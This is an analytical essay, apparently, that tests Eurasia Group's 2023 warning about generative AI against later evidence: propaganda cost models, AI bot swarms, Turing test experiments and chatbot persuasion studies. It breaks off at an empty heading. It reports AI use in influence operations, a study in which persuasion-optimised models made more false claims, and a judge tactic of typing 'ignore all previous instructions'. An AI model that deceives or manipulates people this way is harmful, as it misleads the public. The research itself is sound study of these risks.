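# "Weapons of Mass Disruption": Eurasia Group's 2023 Warning about Generative AI

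## What the report argued in January 2023

On 3 January 2023, Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy in New York, warned about generative AI under the title "Weapons of Mass Disruption". The warning ranked third in *The Top Risks of 2023* (2023), the firm's annual list of ten political dangers, behind a "rogue" Russia and Xi Jinping's grip on China and just ahead of inflation and Iran. Generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video from a short written instruction, was then new to most of the public. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT five weeks earlier and had not yet released the more capable GPT-4.

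Ian Bremmer, who founded Eurasia Group in 1998 and ran it as president, wrote the 2023 Top Risks list with Cliff Kupchan, the firm's chairman. Eurasia Group sells political analysis to companies and investors and owns a media outlet, GZERO Media. Top Risks is free to read and advertises the firm's services.

### How the firm makes and ranks the list

On the day of publication, Bremmer explained how the firm chooses its top risks to Preet Bharara, a former US attorney who hosts a podcast for CAFE. Work starts in September. The whole staff, more than 200 people, suggest what worries them and narrow more than 50 ideas down to ten. The firm ranks these by likelihood, impact and imminence, but it doesn't publish weights for the criteria or assign probabilities to the risks.

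The ranking depends on both events and the staff's expertise. American politics ranked higher in the drafts until the midterm elections of November 2022, when voters rejected most of the candidates for key state offices who denied that Joe Biden had won in 2020. It then fell to eighth place. Bremmer admitted to Bharara that inflation was missing from the 2022 list because the firm had no economics practice until that year.

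Bharara asked why 2023, rather than a later year, should be the tipping point for AI. Bremmer first joked that ChatGPT had written part of the report. It had supplied the title in under five seconds, and Bharara thought the title "kind of lame". Bremmer then answered seriously that GPT-4 was on its way and people would soon be unable to tell who online was a real person. The high ranking therefore rested more on progress he expected within months than on harm already recorded.

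### From cheap content to lost trust

Eurasia Group's *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2023), a two-page section on AI listed as Risk 3, opens with the fall of the Berlin Wall. Bremmer and Kupchan wrote that the United States was then the world's leading exporter of democracy, and that new technology had made societies freer for most of the years since. By 2023 they thought the US had become "the principal exporter of tools that undermine democracy". They blamed the business models behind the growth, not anyone's intentions.

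Bremmer and Kupchan expected large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and must say whether the other party is a human or a machine. These models learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it. Bremmer and Kupchan also expected better deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that show a real person doing or saying something they did not. They wrote that anyone "minimally tech-savvy" could use ChatGPT and the image generator Stable Diffusion.

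The report argued that once content costs almost nothing to make, its volume "rises exponentially" and most citizens can no longer tell fact from fiction. Disinformation, which is false or misleading content spread to deceive, then flourishes. Social media platforms spread it further because they face little regulation and make money by keeping users engaged. This erodes the trust on which commerce and democracy depend.

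One step in this argument is weaker than it looks, because Bremmer and Kupchan relied on both the quantity and the realism of the content without separating them. A larger volume of content makes a single item harder to judge only if the fakes are also good or people have no time to check.

Bremmer and Kupchan listed demagogues first among those who would gain. Politicians would use large numbers of cheap, human-like bots to promote fringe candidates, spread conspiracy theories and deepen polarisation. The two named Donald Trump, Jair Bolsonaro and Viktor Orbán as leaders who had already won elections with the help of disinformation on social media, but added that the new tools would help leaders of any political leaning. Autocrats would gain from surveillance at home and from influence operations abroad, meaning organised and usually covert efforts to sway opinion in a target population.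 Companies would face impersonators, as well as hackers, rivals, activist investors or trolls who could simulate a wave of public anger with reviews, posts and letters to executives. Bremmer compared this to the GameStop affair, in which small investors on social media drove up the price of a video game retailer's shares, and asked Bharara to imagine it with deepfakes.

In the introduction to the whole list, Bremmer and Kupchan traced four of the first five risks, including AI, to a few powerful people who act without oversight, expert advice or checks and balances. They asked whether the "tech centibillionaire" is a bigger threat to global stability than Vladimir Putin or Xi, and said that the answer was unclear but the question was the right one. Bremmer (2023), a video from the same day, paired the two groups in its title, *Aging autocrats and tech bros*. The pairing fits Risk 3 rather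 badly. The two pages on Risk 3 don't name any technology owner or discuss any decision that one might take. The people who do harm in them are politicians, foreign agents, hackers and trolls, and the danger is that so many people have the tools. The closest the section comes to criticizing the owners is a remark that American openness let the technology spread "without guardrails".

Bremmer and Kupchan conceded that AI offers "incredible productivity gains", and said in brackets that they would write more about these gains in any other kind of report. They compared AI to the printing press, nuclear fission and the internet, and argued that people promote the benefits of such technologies but ignore the dangers until a crisis comes. The section's only data are in a chart showing steep growth in the computing power that developers had used to train AI systems. The chart has no data on disinformation,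 trust or elections.

### Seven claims that events can test

Risk 3 contains seven predictions that one can hold against later evidence.

| Claim | Prediction | Wording in Risk 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Language models pass the Turing test. | GPT-3 and GPT-4 "will be able to reliably pass the Turing test" |
| 2 | People lose control of their likeness. | "render control over one's likeness a relic of the past" |
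| 3 | Most citizens cannot tell fact from fiction, and trust erodes. | "impossible for most citizens to reliably distinguish fact from fiction" |
| 4 | Human-like bots serve political actors in the early US primaries and in the Spanish and Pakistani elections. | "low-cost armies of human-like bots"; "We will no doubt see this trend play out this year" |
| 5 | Russia runs AI-aided operations against NATO countries, above all around Poland's 2023 election. | "newly empowered influence operations"; Poland is "the most obvious target" |
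| 6 | China uses the tools for surveillance, propaganda and intimidation abroad. | "tighten surveillance and control"; "intimidate Chinese language communities overseas" |
| 7 | Impersonation and fake sentiment hurt companies and move markets. | "public relations scandals and even stock selloffs"; "market-moving effects" |

The phrase "this year" sets a deadline of December 2023 for every claim, although several describe changes that could hardly finish in twelve months. Some claims are also easier to disprove than others. Claims 4 and 5 name countries and elections, so an observer can check them. But all four countries had disinformation before generative AI existed, and finding more of it would prove little unless AI had produced it. Claim 6 has a similar weakness, since Bremmer and Kupchan noted that Beijing already used facial recognition to track its citizens. Claims 2 and 3 are absolute.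 Read literally, "impossible for most citizens" is very hard to satisfy, while a milder reading, that people would find it harder, would almost certainly come true. Whether claim 1 holds depends on the meaning of "reliably" and the rules of the test.

### Does cheaper content mean more deception?

*Misunderstood mechanics*, an analysis by the Washington think tank Brookings ahead of the 2024 elections, described one camp that expected a deluge of misinformation and another that thought AI might well add to the misinformation around elections, "but with little effect". Bremmer and Kupchan belong to the first camp. The first step of their argument, the fall in cost, is the strongest.

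*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), published in the same month as Top Risks, includes a simple calculation of when a propagandist would save money by having a model write posts and paying a person to discard the bad ones. If a share *p* of the posts is usable, the person reads 1/*p* posts on average to find one. Leaving aside the price of the model, this is cheaper whenever that reading takes less time than writing a post from scratch. If *p* is 20 percent, for example, the person must be able to read five posts in less time than it takes to write one. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, built a fuller model, in which savings begin once roughly 25 percent of the output is usable and reach up to 70 percent of the cost of content for a highly reliable model. Even then, the propagandist still pays 30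 percent of the original cost, so Top Risks exaggerated when it said that barriers to making content "no longer exist". It was right that they were falling, and Musser also found that monitoring by AI companies would do little to raise the cost again as long as propagandists could switch to open-source models.

At least one real campaign supports the second step, from lower cost to higher volume. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied 22,889 articles from DC Weekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. After its operators began rewriting stories with an OpenAI model in September 2023, they published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier part of the period before. Wack and colleagues could not rule out that something else in the operation had also changed.

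Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), however, argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that demand, not supply, limits how much misinformation people consume. They argued that extra supply would matter only if misinformation were scarce or if people wanted misinformation they could not find, and they saw no evidence of either. Misinformation is plentiful and free online, yet the average user consumes very little of it. A small and very active minority consumes most of it, and those people seek it out because they distrust institutions or are strong partisans. Conspiracy theories are easy to find in every country but are more popular in the more corrupt ones, which also points to demand. Attention is finite too, and making text easier to produce does not make it easier to reach people. Simon, Altay and Mercier estimated that reliable content so outweighs misinformation that AI would have to raise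 the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it raises the appeal of reliable content to reverse the balance.

After the 2024 elections, Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, divided the argument from quantity into three premises: AI must help the producers of misinformation more than it helps everyone else, the output must reach people and hold their attention, and it must then persuade them. They granted the first premise for the sake of argument, called the second the main bottleneck, and on the third cited the poor record of mass persuasion in general. They also doubted that a flood of AI content could spoil public debate without changing any votes, since most people get their political news from a few sources they already trust. But they allowed that AI content might matter more on subjects where little other information circulates.

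Risk 3 does address distribution, through platforms that reward engagement. But those platforms reward anything that holds attention, and Bremmer and Kupchan gave no reason why AI-made falsehoods should hold it better than older kinds of falsehood, or than football and celebrity gossip. The objection is strong against the argument that a greater volume of falsehoods leads to confusion.

It is weaker against the bots, because an account that joins groups, gains followers and likes other people's posts is itself a means of distribution. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) described "swarms" of AI agents that keep lasting identities, coordinate toward a shared aim and adapt to reactions with little human oversight. Such agents could sway people without winning arguments, by making an opinion look popular, since people tend to adjust their views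 to what their peers seem to think. The best-known precedent was the human-run Twitter campaign by Russia's Internet Research Agency in 2016. One percent of users saw 70 percent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. A sceptic can take this as a sign that such campaigns do not work, but Schroeder and colleagues thought it showed how much cost and slow pace limit human operators, and argued that AI could lift those limits.

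In late 2026 this reply still rested mostly on what the technology could do. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, reported no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale, and expected teams of humans and AI to come first. Murero (2026), in *Coordinated online manipulation in the era of generative AI*, reviewed three years of research and found considerably stronger evidence for AI-assisted writing than for autonomous campaigns. Murero added that covert influence is hard to detect and measure, so a lack of evidence should not be taken to mean that it isn't happening. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, wrote that the catastrophe some had feared in 2024 did not come, but that this "should not be mistaken for stability".

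Simon, Altay and Mercier drew mainly on wealthy democracies with competitive media, and they accepted that the harm might be greater elsewhere. Bremmer had said in his video that "brittle democracies in the developing world" were the most exposed. The work on Africa by Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues supports him only in part. In 2025 about 36 percent of people in the region used the internet, against 74 percent worldwide, and radio was still the most common source of news across 38 surveyed countries. Bots cannot directly reach people who are offline. But the minority who are online include journalists, politicians and religious leaders whose posts are repeated on radio talk shows and by word of mouth, and by then the clues to a falsehood's origin may be gone.

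Trust could also fall without anyone believing a fake. Schroeder, Cha and their co-authors expected people to trust platforms less once they realised how much online speech might come from machines. The sceptics answered that exaggerated warnings about AI can themselves lower trust in accurate news. It is hard to tell from a survey which of the two caused a fall in trust, so the second half of Claim 3 is hard to settle.

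The dispute has little bearing on Claims 2 and 7. Demand limits what a mass audience reads, but a forged announcement has to fool traders for only a few minutes, and someone who imitates an executive's voice may need to fool only one employee. Simon, Altay and Mercier themselves wrote that alarm about misinformation might overshadow the problems of scams, identity theft and non-consensual pornography.

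### Two tensions inside the report

On the day the list came out, Kupchan said in the press release that threats to democracy's future "look overrated now". He pointed to weak leadership in Russia, China and Iran, a more cohesive European Union and the calm American midterms. In the same release, Eurasia Group (2023) summed up Risk 3 as a danger to democracy from autocrats and demagogues. Bremmer's distinction between brittle and resilient democracies partly reconciles these statements, since strong institutions could hold while weak ones gave way, but Risk 3 does not keep to it. Of the four countries whose elections it names, only Pakistan is a brittle democracy in the developing world; the others are the United States, Spain and Poland. In its last sentence, AI threatens the political system that produced it, meaning America's, while Bremmer said in his video that eighth place for the US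 "functionally means it's not there". Elsewhere in the list, he and Kupchan told readers to discount a populist surge in Europe and expected a pro-EU coalition to take power in Poland, the country they had named as Russia's most obvious target.

The other tension is over whether Top Risks is a forecast. "It's not about prediction", Bremmer and Kupchan wrote on the last page, where they called their work "the art of what's not possible". Yet the firm's website described the list as an "annual forecast", and the headline of the press release promised "predictions". Risk 3 states nearly every claim with an unqualified "will", and uses "no doubt" in the one about elections. In the interview with Bharara, Bremmer put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon at 5 to 10 percent, but he gave no such figure for any of the claims about AI. When one of those claims fails, a reader therefore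 cannot tell whether it was a bad forecast or a reasonable one that turned out wrong. He and Kupchan did promise to leave the list on the firm's homepage all year and to review in December how they had done.

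## How the media received it and how the firm judged itself

Most outlets that covered the list simply repeated it. CBS News, in *Top geopolitical risks for 2023 include Russia, "weapons of mass disruption"* (2023), printed the ten titles and quoted Bremmer on "aging dictators and tech bros", but explained Risk 3 only as covering technology like artificial intelligence. The Hill's *Risk advisory firm unveils top threats of 2023* (2023) gave Risk 3 two short paragraphs, and the second was a quotation about armies of bots.

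Unlike the other two outlets, Canada's Global News devoted a whole article to Risk 3. *From deepfakes to ChatGPT, misinformation thrives with AI advancements* (2023) quoted both the Turing test claim and the sentence naming the American, Spanish and Pakistani elections. It also cited a University of Calgary study of at least six million tweets and retweets, which traced many posts about the war in Ukraine to Russia and China. The study was evidence of disinformation in Canada, but it came out in June 2022, before ChatGPT. None of the three outlets quoted an outside expert on whether the AI forecasts were likely to come true.

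### What changed in the retelling

Bremmer himself changed the forecast when he repeated it in *The Top 10 Global Risks of 2023*, a column for TIME (Bremmer, 2023). He cut Risk 3 to two paragraphs, leaving out the danger to companies and the named elections. He also wrote that language models "will pass the Turing test", without the word "reliably", which made the forecast easier to fulfil.

Bremmer put the same claim more dramatically on television that week. MediaPost's *The Leading Exporter Of Weapons Of Mass Disruption* (2023) quotes him telling MSNBC that 2023 "is the year when artificial intelligence breaks the Turing Test" and that viewers would be unable to tell a bot from a human being. The columnist then attributed to him the statement that the technology "has now passed" the test. Within days, the columnist was reporting a forecast as fact, though nobody had run a test in between.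 Bremmer also used stronger wording on air about the tools America exports, saying that they "destroy" democracy, where the report's word was "undermine."

MediaPost, an advertising trade publication, added an argument of its own. Bremmer and Kupchan had blamed the platforms' business models without discussing who pays for them. The columnist wrote that advertisers do, and that the industry was therefore complicit. But he doubted that the big agencies could do much to change the platforms, because the platforms now earn most of their revenue from small and medium-sized businesses, which have no organised voice.

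In interviews, Bremmer put more weight on companies than on elections. When Bharara asked on the CAFE podcast whether the main danger was fake videos of politicians, Bremmer said he had been thinking about companies and their reputations. Six weeks later, Warner (2023) interviewed him in Dubai for *AI is a 'weapon of mass disruption', Ian Bremmer warns*, published in The National, a UAE newspaper. Bremmer returned to GameStop, whose shares had gained 1,600 percent in early 2021, and imagined credible bots "bringing down a big company" in the same way. The comparison is loose, since the GameStop crowd had pushed a share price up. He also imagined an AI-driven campaign against a new vaccine. The shift toward companies may reflect the interests of the firm's clients.

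Later in 2023 he widened the warning again. He told Fox News (2023) that AI would give millions of people something "vastly more dangerous than an AR-15", and spoke of autonomous drones and engineered viruses. Risk 3 had been about persuasion, impersonation and surveillance. Someone who heard only the later interview could credit Eurasia Group with a much broader forecast than it published.

GZERO Media, the firm's own outlet, was more careful on one point. *Be very scared of AI + social media in politics* (2023) opened with a paragraph written by a chatbot, but conceded that bots could not yet meddle in elections on their own and said that people would use them to do it "better and faster". Its main examples were the troll army that had helped Ferdinand Marcos Jr. win the Philippine election of 2022, which predated the new tools, and a hypothetical fake video of Muslims slaughtering a cow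 in India.

### Little independent criticism

Outside assessments of the firm's forecasting are scarce, and the most substantial one predates Risk 3. In 2022 The New Republic reviewed Bremmer's book *The Power of Crisis* and argued that he is often wrong but always sounds sure. Its main example was his claim, days after Jair Bolsonaro's inauguration, that the new Brazilian president posed no risk to the country's institutions. The review also quoted the critic Aaron Timms, who wrote in The Baffler that Bremmer's only good predictions were those "with a 100 percent probability of success".

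Both criticisms apply to Risk 3, which mixes very confident claims with some that were almost certain to come true. But picking out bad calls does not measure the firm's overall accuracy, and nobody outside the firm seems to have scored the Top Risks series from year to year. Scoring it would be hard because the standard methods compare a forecaster's stated probabilities with what happened, and Top Risks gives no probabilities. A scorer would first have to decide what each risk predicted, and much of the result would depend on that decision.

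### Would regulation wait for a crisis?

Bremmer made one forecast in interviews that readers can check. *Navigating 2023's global risks, from Russia to AI* (Brancaccio and Dang, 2023) contains his conversation with the American radio programme Marketplace, published two days after the list came out. When David Brancaccio suggested that governments might regulate the technology industry more strictly, Bremmer thought that this belonged in a five- or ten-year forecast, because governments usually need a big crisis before they act. He compared it with Ukraine, where Russia's first invasion in 2014 brought a weak response and the full invasion of 2022 a strong one. No one would break the technology companies' hold on the digital world, he said, "unless there's a major crisis". In February he told Warner that one of AI's many small problems would become such a crisis "in short order", after which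 governments would "hammer it hard".

Bremmer's main argument in *The Power of Crisis* was that crises force governments to cooperate, and he had named disruptive technology as one of three coming threats. He gave Bharara a variation on this argument, saying that earlier automation had hurt people without political influence, but AI might threaten lawyers, accountants and their children, the kind of people who can get laws changed.

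Governments did more in 2023 than Bremmer had expected. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October, and in December the European Union reached political agreement on its AI Act, which regulates uses of AI according to their risk. Neither followed a crisis of the kind he had described, and the EU had been working on its law since 2021. *Ungoverned AI* (2024), the AI section of Eurasia Group's next annual list, called the order "groundbreaking". It also listed a declaration on AI safety that the United States and China had both signed.

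Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and began to apply in stages in 2025, although the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone its rules for high-risk uses. So Bremmer was wrong about Europe but closer to right about the United States, where the federal rules issued without a crisis did not last.

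He could reply that he had meant something stronger. On Marketplace he spoke of antitrust cases and of ending the companies' control over their own platforms, and the AI Act does neither. But if only rules that break the companies' power count as serious, almost no law passed in calm times could prove him wrong. The crisis he expected "in short order" had not arrived by the following January, when Eurasia Group's *Top Risks 2024* (2024) still placed it in the future and predicted that governments would respond "only after things break". Eurasia Group added that once leaders lost interest in AI, it would take a major crisis to bring it to the fore "again", which implies that AI had already come to the fore without one.

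### The firm's look back on 2023

As promised, Bremmer reviewed all ten risks in *Hold us accountable*, in the first days of January 2024, a week before the next edition. He called the energy forecast the "biggest miss" of the year, because he and Kupchan had expected oil above $100 a barrel and it peaked just under $95. The inflation forecast "mainly missed the mark", and he thought in hindsight it should have ranked lower than fourth.

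By contrast, he thought the firm had been "furthest ahead of the curve" on Risk 3. He argued that very few political leaders had been thinking about AI a year earlier, but now decision-makers in America, China and Europe were, and "the UN is on the case now too". Anticipating this attention is a real achievement. A company that read Risk 3 in January 2023 learned early what governments would spend the year discussing, and that may be much of what clients pay a political risk consultancy for.

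But attention is a poor measure of the harm that Risk 3 had predicted. Leaders could have focused on AI because ChatGPT was popular, because AI promised economic growth or because people such as Bremmer were warning them about it. Bremmer wrote that AI "will enable disinformation on a massive scale", fuel mistrust and empower demagogues. These had been forecasts for 2023, and a year later he repeated them as forecasts without saying whether any had come true. He did not mention the American primaries or the elections in Spain and Pakistan. He came closest to reporting such harm under the Russia risk, where he wrote that Russian disinformation was "picking up" inside NATO countries, but he named no country and did not mention AI.

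Bremmer judged the oil and AI forecasts differently largely because of how he and Kupchan had written them. The oil forecast gave a price and a date, so he could not miss that it had failed. Risk 3, the AI forecast, had no numbers, which left him free to choose afterwards how to measure it.

Bremmer also had a personal connection to one piece of his evidence. The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members*, dated 26 October 2023, lists him as a member of the UN's new advisory body on AI, alongside executives from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. In *What Global AI Governance Must Do*, Bremmer, Artigas and colleagues describe themselves as members of its executive committee. Bremmer did not mention his membership in the look back, but he and Kupchan disclosed it a week later in the 2024 edition.

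### AI in the 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions

Technology was already prominent on the list before ChatGPT. GZERO Media's *A look back at "Top Risks 2022"* shows "Technopolar world", a risk about the power of information technology over daily life, in second place for 2022. After 2023, AI moved down the list, and the AI danger it described changed each year.

| Edition | Rank | Title | Main danger | The firm's later verdict |
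|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | Weapons of mass disruption | Cheap, human-like content and bots | "furthest ahead of the curve" |
| 2024 | 4 | Ungoverned AI | Rules fall behind; disinformation; spread of powerful models | Some distorted politics, greater disruption still ahead |
| 2025 | 8 | AI unbound | Light regulation and failing cooperation | "may have been a bit early" |
| 2026 | 8 | AI eats its users | Companies exploit their users for revenue | None by early December 2026 |

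In the 2024 edition, Bremmer and Kupchan gave four reasons why rules would fall behind: governments would agree only on weak measures, governments would lose interest, countries and companies would abandon voluntary commitments, and the technology would move too fast. They also made a stronger claim about disinformation than in 2023, writing in *Ungoverned AI* that a crisis in global democracy was now more likely to come from AI-made and algorithm-driven disinformation "than any other factor". Yet they admitted that much of the recent misinformation about the wars in Ukraine and Gaza had spread without AI. They also dropped the deadline, writing that AI "may or may not" disrupt markets or geopolitics that year, "but sooner or later it will", a forecast that no event in 2024 could have contradicted. They did predict that GPT-5 would be released in 2024, but it came out more than seven months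 after the year ended.

The firm's own media company graded these later predictions. In December 2024, GZERO Media's *A look back at the Top Risks of 2024* reported that AI had distorted politics in Romania, South Korea and Pakistan, but that the technologies "remain in their infancy". It did not describe what had happened in any of the three countries. Risk 3 had included Pakistan's election among those expected in 2023, but it took place in February 2024. The review also left out the main prediction, that regulation would falter.

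A year later, GZERO Media's *Top risks of 2025, reviewed* called "AI unbound" the hardest risk to evaluate because so much AI development happens out of view. That reason is odd, because Eurasia Group's *AI Unbound* (2025) had predicted that most governments would choose lighter regulation and that international cooperation would falter, both of which happen largely in public. The review instead cited China's success in getting Washington to allow chip exports and the Communist Party's ability to contain any threat from AI to its politics, neither of which settles whether governments had chosen light rules.

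The reviewers disclose their ties to the firm. Willis Sparks, who graded the 2024 list, said he had contributed to Top Risks for 20 years, and the reviewer in GZERO Media's *Reviewing the Top Risks of 2020* told readers, "Ian Bremmer is my boss". They also acknowledge errors, and the 2025 review called the forecast of a breakdown between the US and China the least accurate on the list. The weakness of the AI verdicts comes more from the forecasts, which left the reviewers to decide what would count as a miss.

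By 2026 the subject had changed almost completely. Eurasia Group's *Top Risks 2026* (2026) argued that AI companies needed far more revenue to meet investors' expectations, and that some would get it by copying social media. They would put advertising into conversations, offer erotica, and design companions that keep people talking and steer what they buy and believe. Bremmer and Kupchan also feared that people who leave concentration and reading to a machine would become worse citizens. They cited a 2025 survey in which 42 percent of American high-school students said that they or their friends had used AI for companionship, which shows that the habit is common but not that it is harmful.

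This version fits the phrase "tech bros" much better than Risk 3 did, because the danger now came from decisions that the owners of AI companies make. Its rank of eighth was odd, because Bremmer and Kupchan called the AI boom "the greatest opportunity and danger humanity has ever created" in the same list, as Axios quoted in *Ian Bremmer* (2026). The ranking counts imminence as well as impact, so the rank and the quotation are consistent if the worst was still some years away. The bot armies and deepfakes of 2023 no longer appeared in the AI section. Bremmer and Kupchan still expected Russian disinformation in German regional elections and in Hungary, Bulgaria and Slovenia, but they discussed it under Russia's hybrid war with NATO and did not mention AI there.

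## What experiments and surveys show about imitation, deception and trust

Claim 1, that language models would "reliably pass the Turing test", is the easiest of the seven to check by experiment. *Does GPT-4 Pass the Turing Test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports the first of a series of such experiments at the University of California San Diego. Claim 3 is harder to check because it combines three effects. People may fail to notice that a machine wrote something, believe something false, or stop trusting things that are true, and any of these can happen without the others.

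### What counts as a pass

The two researchers used two versions of the test. In the two-party version, the judge chats with one partner for up to five minutes before giving a verdict. In the three-party version, which Alan Turing described in 1950, the judge chats with a human and a machine side by side and picks out the human. Both versions also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. If judges can't spot even ELIZA, they are probably not paying attention, and their verdicts on better machines mean little.

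Turing set no clear pass mark for his test. He predicted that by about 2000 an average judge with five minutes to ask questions would pick correctly at most 70 percent of the time, and some later writers turned this into a rule that a machine passes if it fools 30 percent of judges. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper about a related imitation game, treats the figure as a prediction separate from the test. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), Jones and Bergen called the 30 percent mark arbitrary and used 50 percent, the score a machine would get if judges guessed at random.

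### GPT-4 against the coin toss

In the first results, from October 2023, judges took GPT-4 for a human in 41 percent of games when it used its best prompt, the written instructions that told the model how to behave. They took real people for human in 63 percent of games and ELIZA in 27 percent. GPT-3.5, the successor to the GPT-3 named in Risk 3, did worse than ELIZA, at 14 percent. *Who are you?* reports a similar result from an online game that year with more than 1.5 million players. Players chatted for two minutes, and those who faced a bot recognised it 60 percent of the time.

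GPT-4 passed the Turing test by the 30 percent rule before the end of 2023, and a defender of Risk 3 could cite that as sufficient. But ELIZA came within three points of that threshold, so a machine needs almost no skill with language to reach it.

In April 2024 Jones and Bergen published a revised version of their paper, covering 4,730 games. GPT-4's score had risen to 49.7 percent with the best prompt, against 66 percent for real people. That prompt's instructions were to be young, sassy and brief, to misspell words and to be bad at maths. With the worst prompt GPT-4 scored 6 percent, though in only 18 games. In May they reported a randomised trial with 500 paid participants, in which GPT-4 scored 54 percent and real people 67 percent.

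Jones and Bergen counted GPT-4's 54 percent as a pass because judges who faced it did no better than chance. But judges called real people human 67 percent of the time. At these rates, judges who held 100 chats with GPT-4 and 100 with humans would be right about 46 of the first group and 67 of the second. That is 113 of 200, or about 57 percent, which is poor but better than guessing. A machine that judges couldn't tell from a person would also score 67 percent, so 50 percent is a generous pass mark in a two-party test.

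### Side by side with a human

The three-party test removes this problem. The judge must pick one of the two partners as the human, so their scores add up to 100 percent, and a score of 50 percent means judges cannot tell the machine from a person. The test is also harder for the machine because the judge can compare it with a real human. In earlier three-party tests of older language models, judges picked out the machine more than 90 percent of the time.

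In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran 1,023 five-minute games with 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. They first released these results in 2025. Judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real human in 73 percent of its games. Llama 3.1, which anyone can download, won 56 percent, and ELIZA won 23 percent. Because five minutes might be too short, Jones and Bergen then ran a 15-minute version with 205 new participants. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5, which won 59 percent.

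| Results | Version of the test | Model | Judges took the model for human | Judges took real people for human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Two-party, 5 minutes | GPT-4, best prompt | 41% | 63% |
| April 2024 (revised) | Two-party, 5 minutes | GPT-4, best prompt | 49.7% | 66% |
| May 2024 | Two-party, 5 minutes | GPT-4 | 54% | 67% |
| 2025, in print May 2026 | Three-party, 5 minutes | GPT-4.5 | 73% | 27% |
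| In print May 2026 | Three-party, 15 minutes | GPT-5 | 59% | 41% |

A score of 73 percent is odd, because a perfect imitation of a person should get 50 percent. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that judges rely on their own ideas of how humans and machines behave, and GPT-4.5 fitted their idea of a human better than the human players did. Jones and Bergen also concede that the human players might have caught up if they had also been told to act a part.

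The winning prompt told the models to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. When GPT-4.5 was simply told to convince the judge that it was human, it won only 36 percent of the time. This dependence on the prompt is a fair objection to treating the test as a measure of intelligence. It has little force against Risk 3, which was about bots that political actors would set up on purpose, because someone who runs a thousand fake accounts has to write the prompt only once.

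The results may not apply equally to other judges. The undergraduates, who could ask each other about campus life, did better than the online workers, and against Llama they picked the human slightly more than half the time. None of the judges was an expert or had a financial stake in the answer. Judges who typed nonsense or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions were right most often, but few tried either. Knowing a lot about language models didn't help.

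Claim 1 was therefore false at the end of 2023, unless the pass mark was set so low that ELIZA could nearly reach it. It became true in a loose sense in May 2024 and in the strict sense in 2025, about two years late. In Bremmer and Kupchan's favour, the version of GPT-4 that scored 54 percent dates from June 2023, so the model existed in time and only the demonstration came later. Bremmer's claim on television that 2023 was the year AI "breaks" the Turing test was still premature.

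### Failing to spot a machine is not believing a lie

The Turing test results do not establish that citizens have lost the ability to tell "fact from fiction". They show that judges can mistake a bot for a person, but this does not mean the judges were misled about what is true, since AI can write accurate text and people can write lies. The tests also used only typed chat, while Risk 3 also covers fake pictures, voices and videos.

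*Echoes of Doubt*, a study of whether training in AI literacy helps readers, treats telling genuine news from false as a separate skill. Because misinformation is rare, as the critics of Risk 3 stressed, too much suspicion can do more damage than too little. A reader might see 100 news items, of which five are false. If a warning about AI makes her reject two more of the false ones but also one in ten of the true ones, she avoids two errors and makes nine or ten new ones.

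### How far chatbots move opinions

Researchers have also tested whether AI can change what people believe. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults chat with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive chat.

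The most capable models moved opinion by roughly 9 to 12 points compared with the control group. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36 to 42 percent of the original shift. GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive in a chat than through a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52 percent more. These figures imply that the message alone moved opinion by about 7 points.

Studies disagree about whether conversation makes AI more persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the individual were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the studies that found no gain from conversation were smaller. The two teams had similar results on tailoring. When Hackenburg's team gave the models personal information about the participant,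 persuasion rose by less than half a point on average.

Replies with many factual claims were the most persuasive. Prompting the model to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values were less effective. Extra training also helped. Hackenburg's team built a second model that predicted which of a dozen possible replies would persuade best, and used it to choose the replies of a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop. The small model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o. This partly supports the warning that powerful tools would reach almost everyone. But the team trained the predictor on more than 56,000 conversations with study participants, far more than Risk 3's "minimally tech-savvy" user could collect.

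Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. The team checked claims mostly with another AI model, which it had compared with professional human fact-checkers, and 81 percent of all claims were rated accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, however, the share was 62 percent, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The team estimated that a model with every advantage combined would move opinion by 16 points, and by 26 among people who disagreed at the start, with about 30 percent of its claims inaccurate. In *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News that a chatbot that has to keep producing facts will "run out of good ones".

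When Hackenburg's team told one model to make up information, the model became less accurate but no more persuasive. The number of claims affected persuasion, and the false ones seem to have been a by-product. Participants did not appear to punish the model much for its errors, which gives some support to Claim 3. That support is indirect, because the team measured changes in opinion and did not ask people to sort true claims from false ones.

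### Voters in three countries

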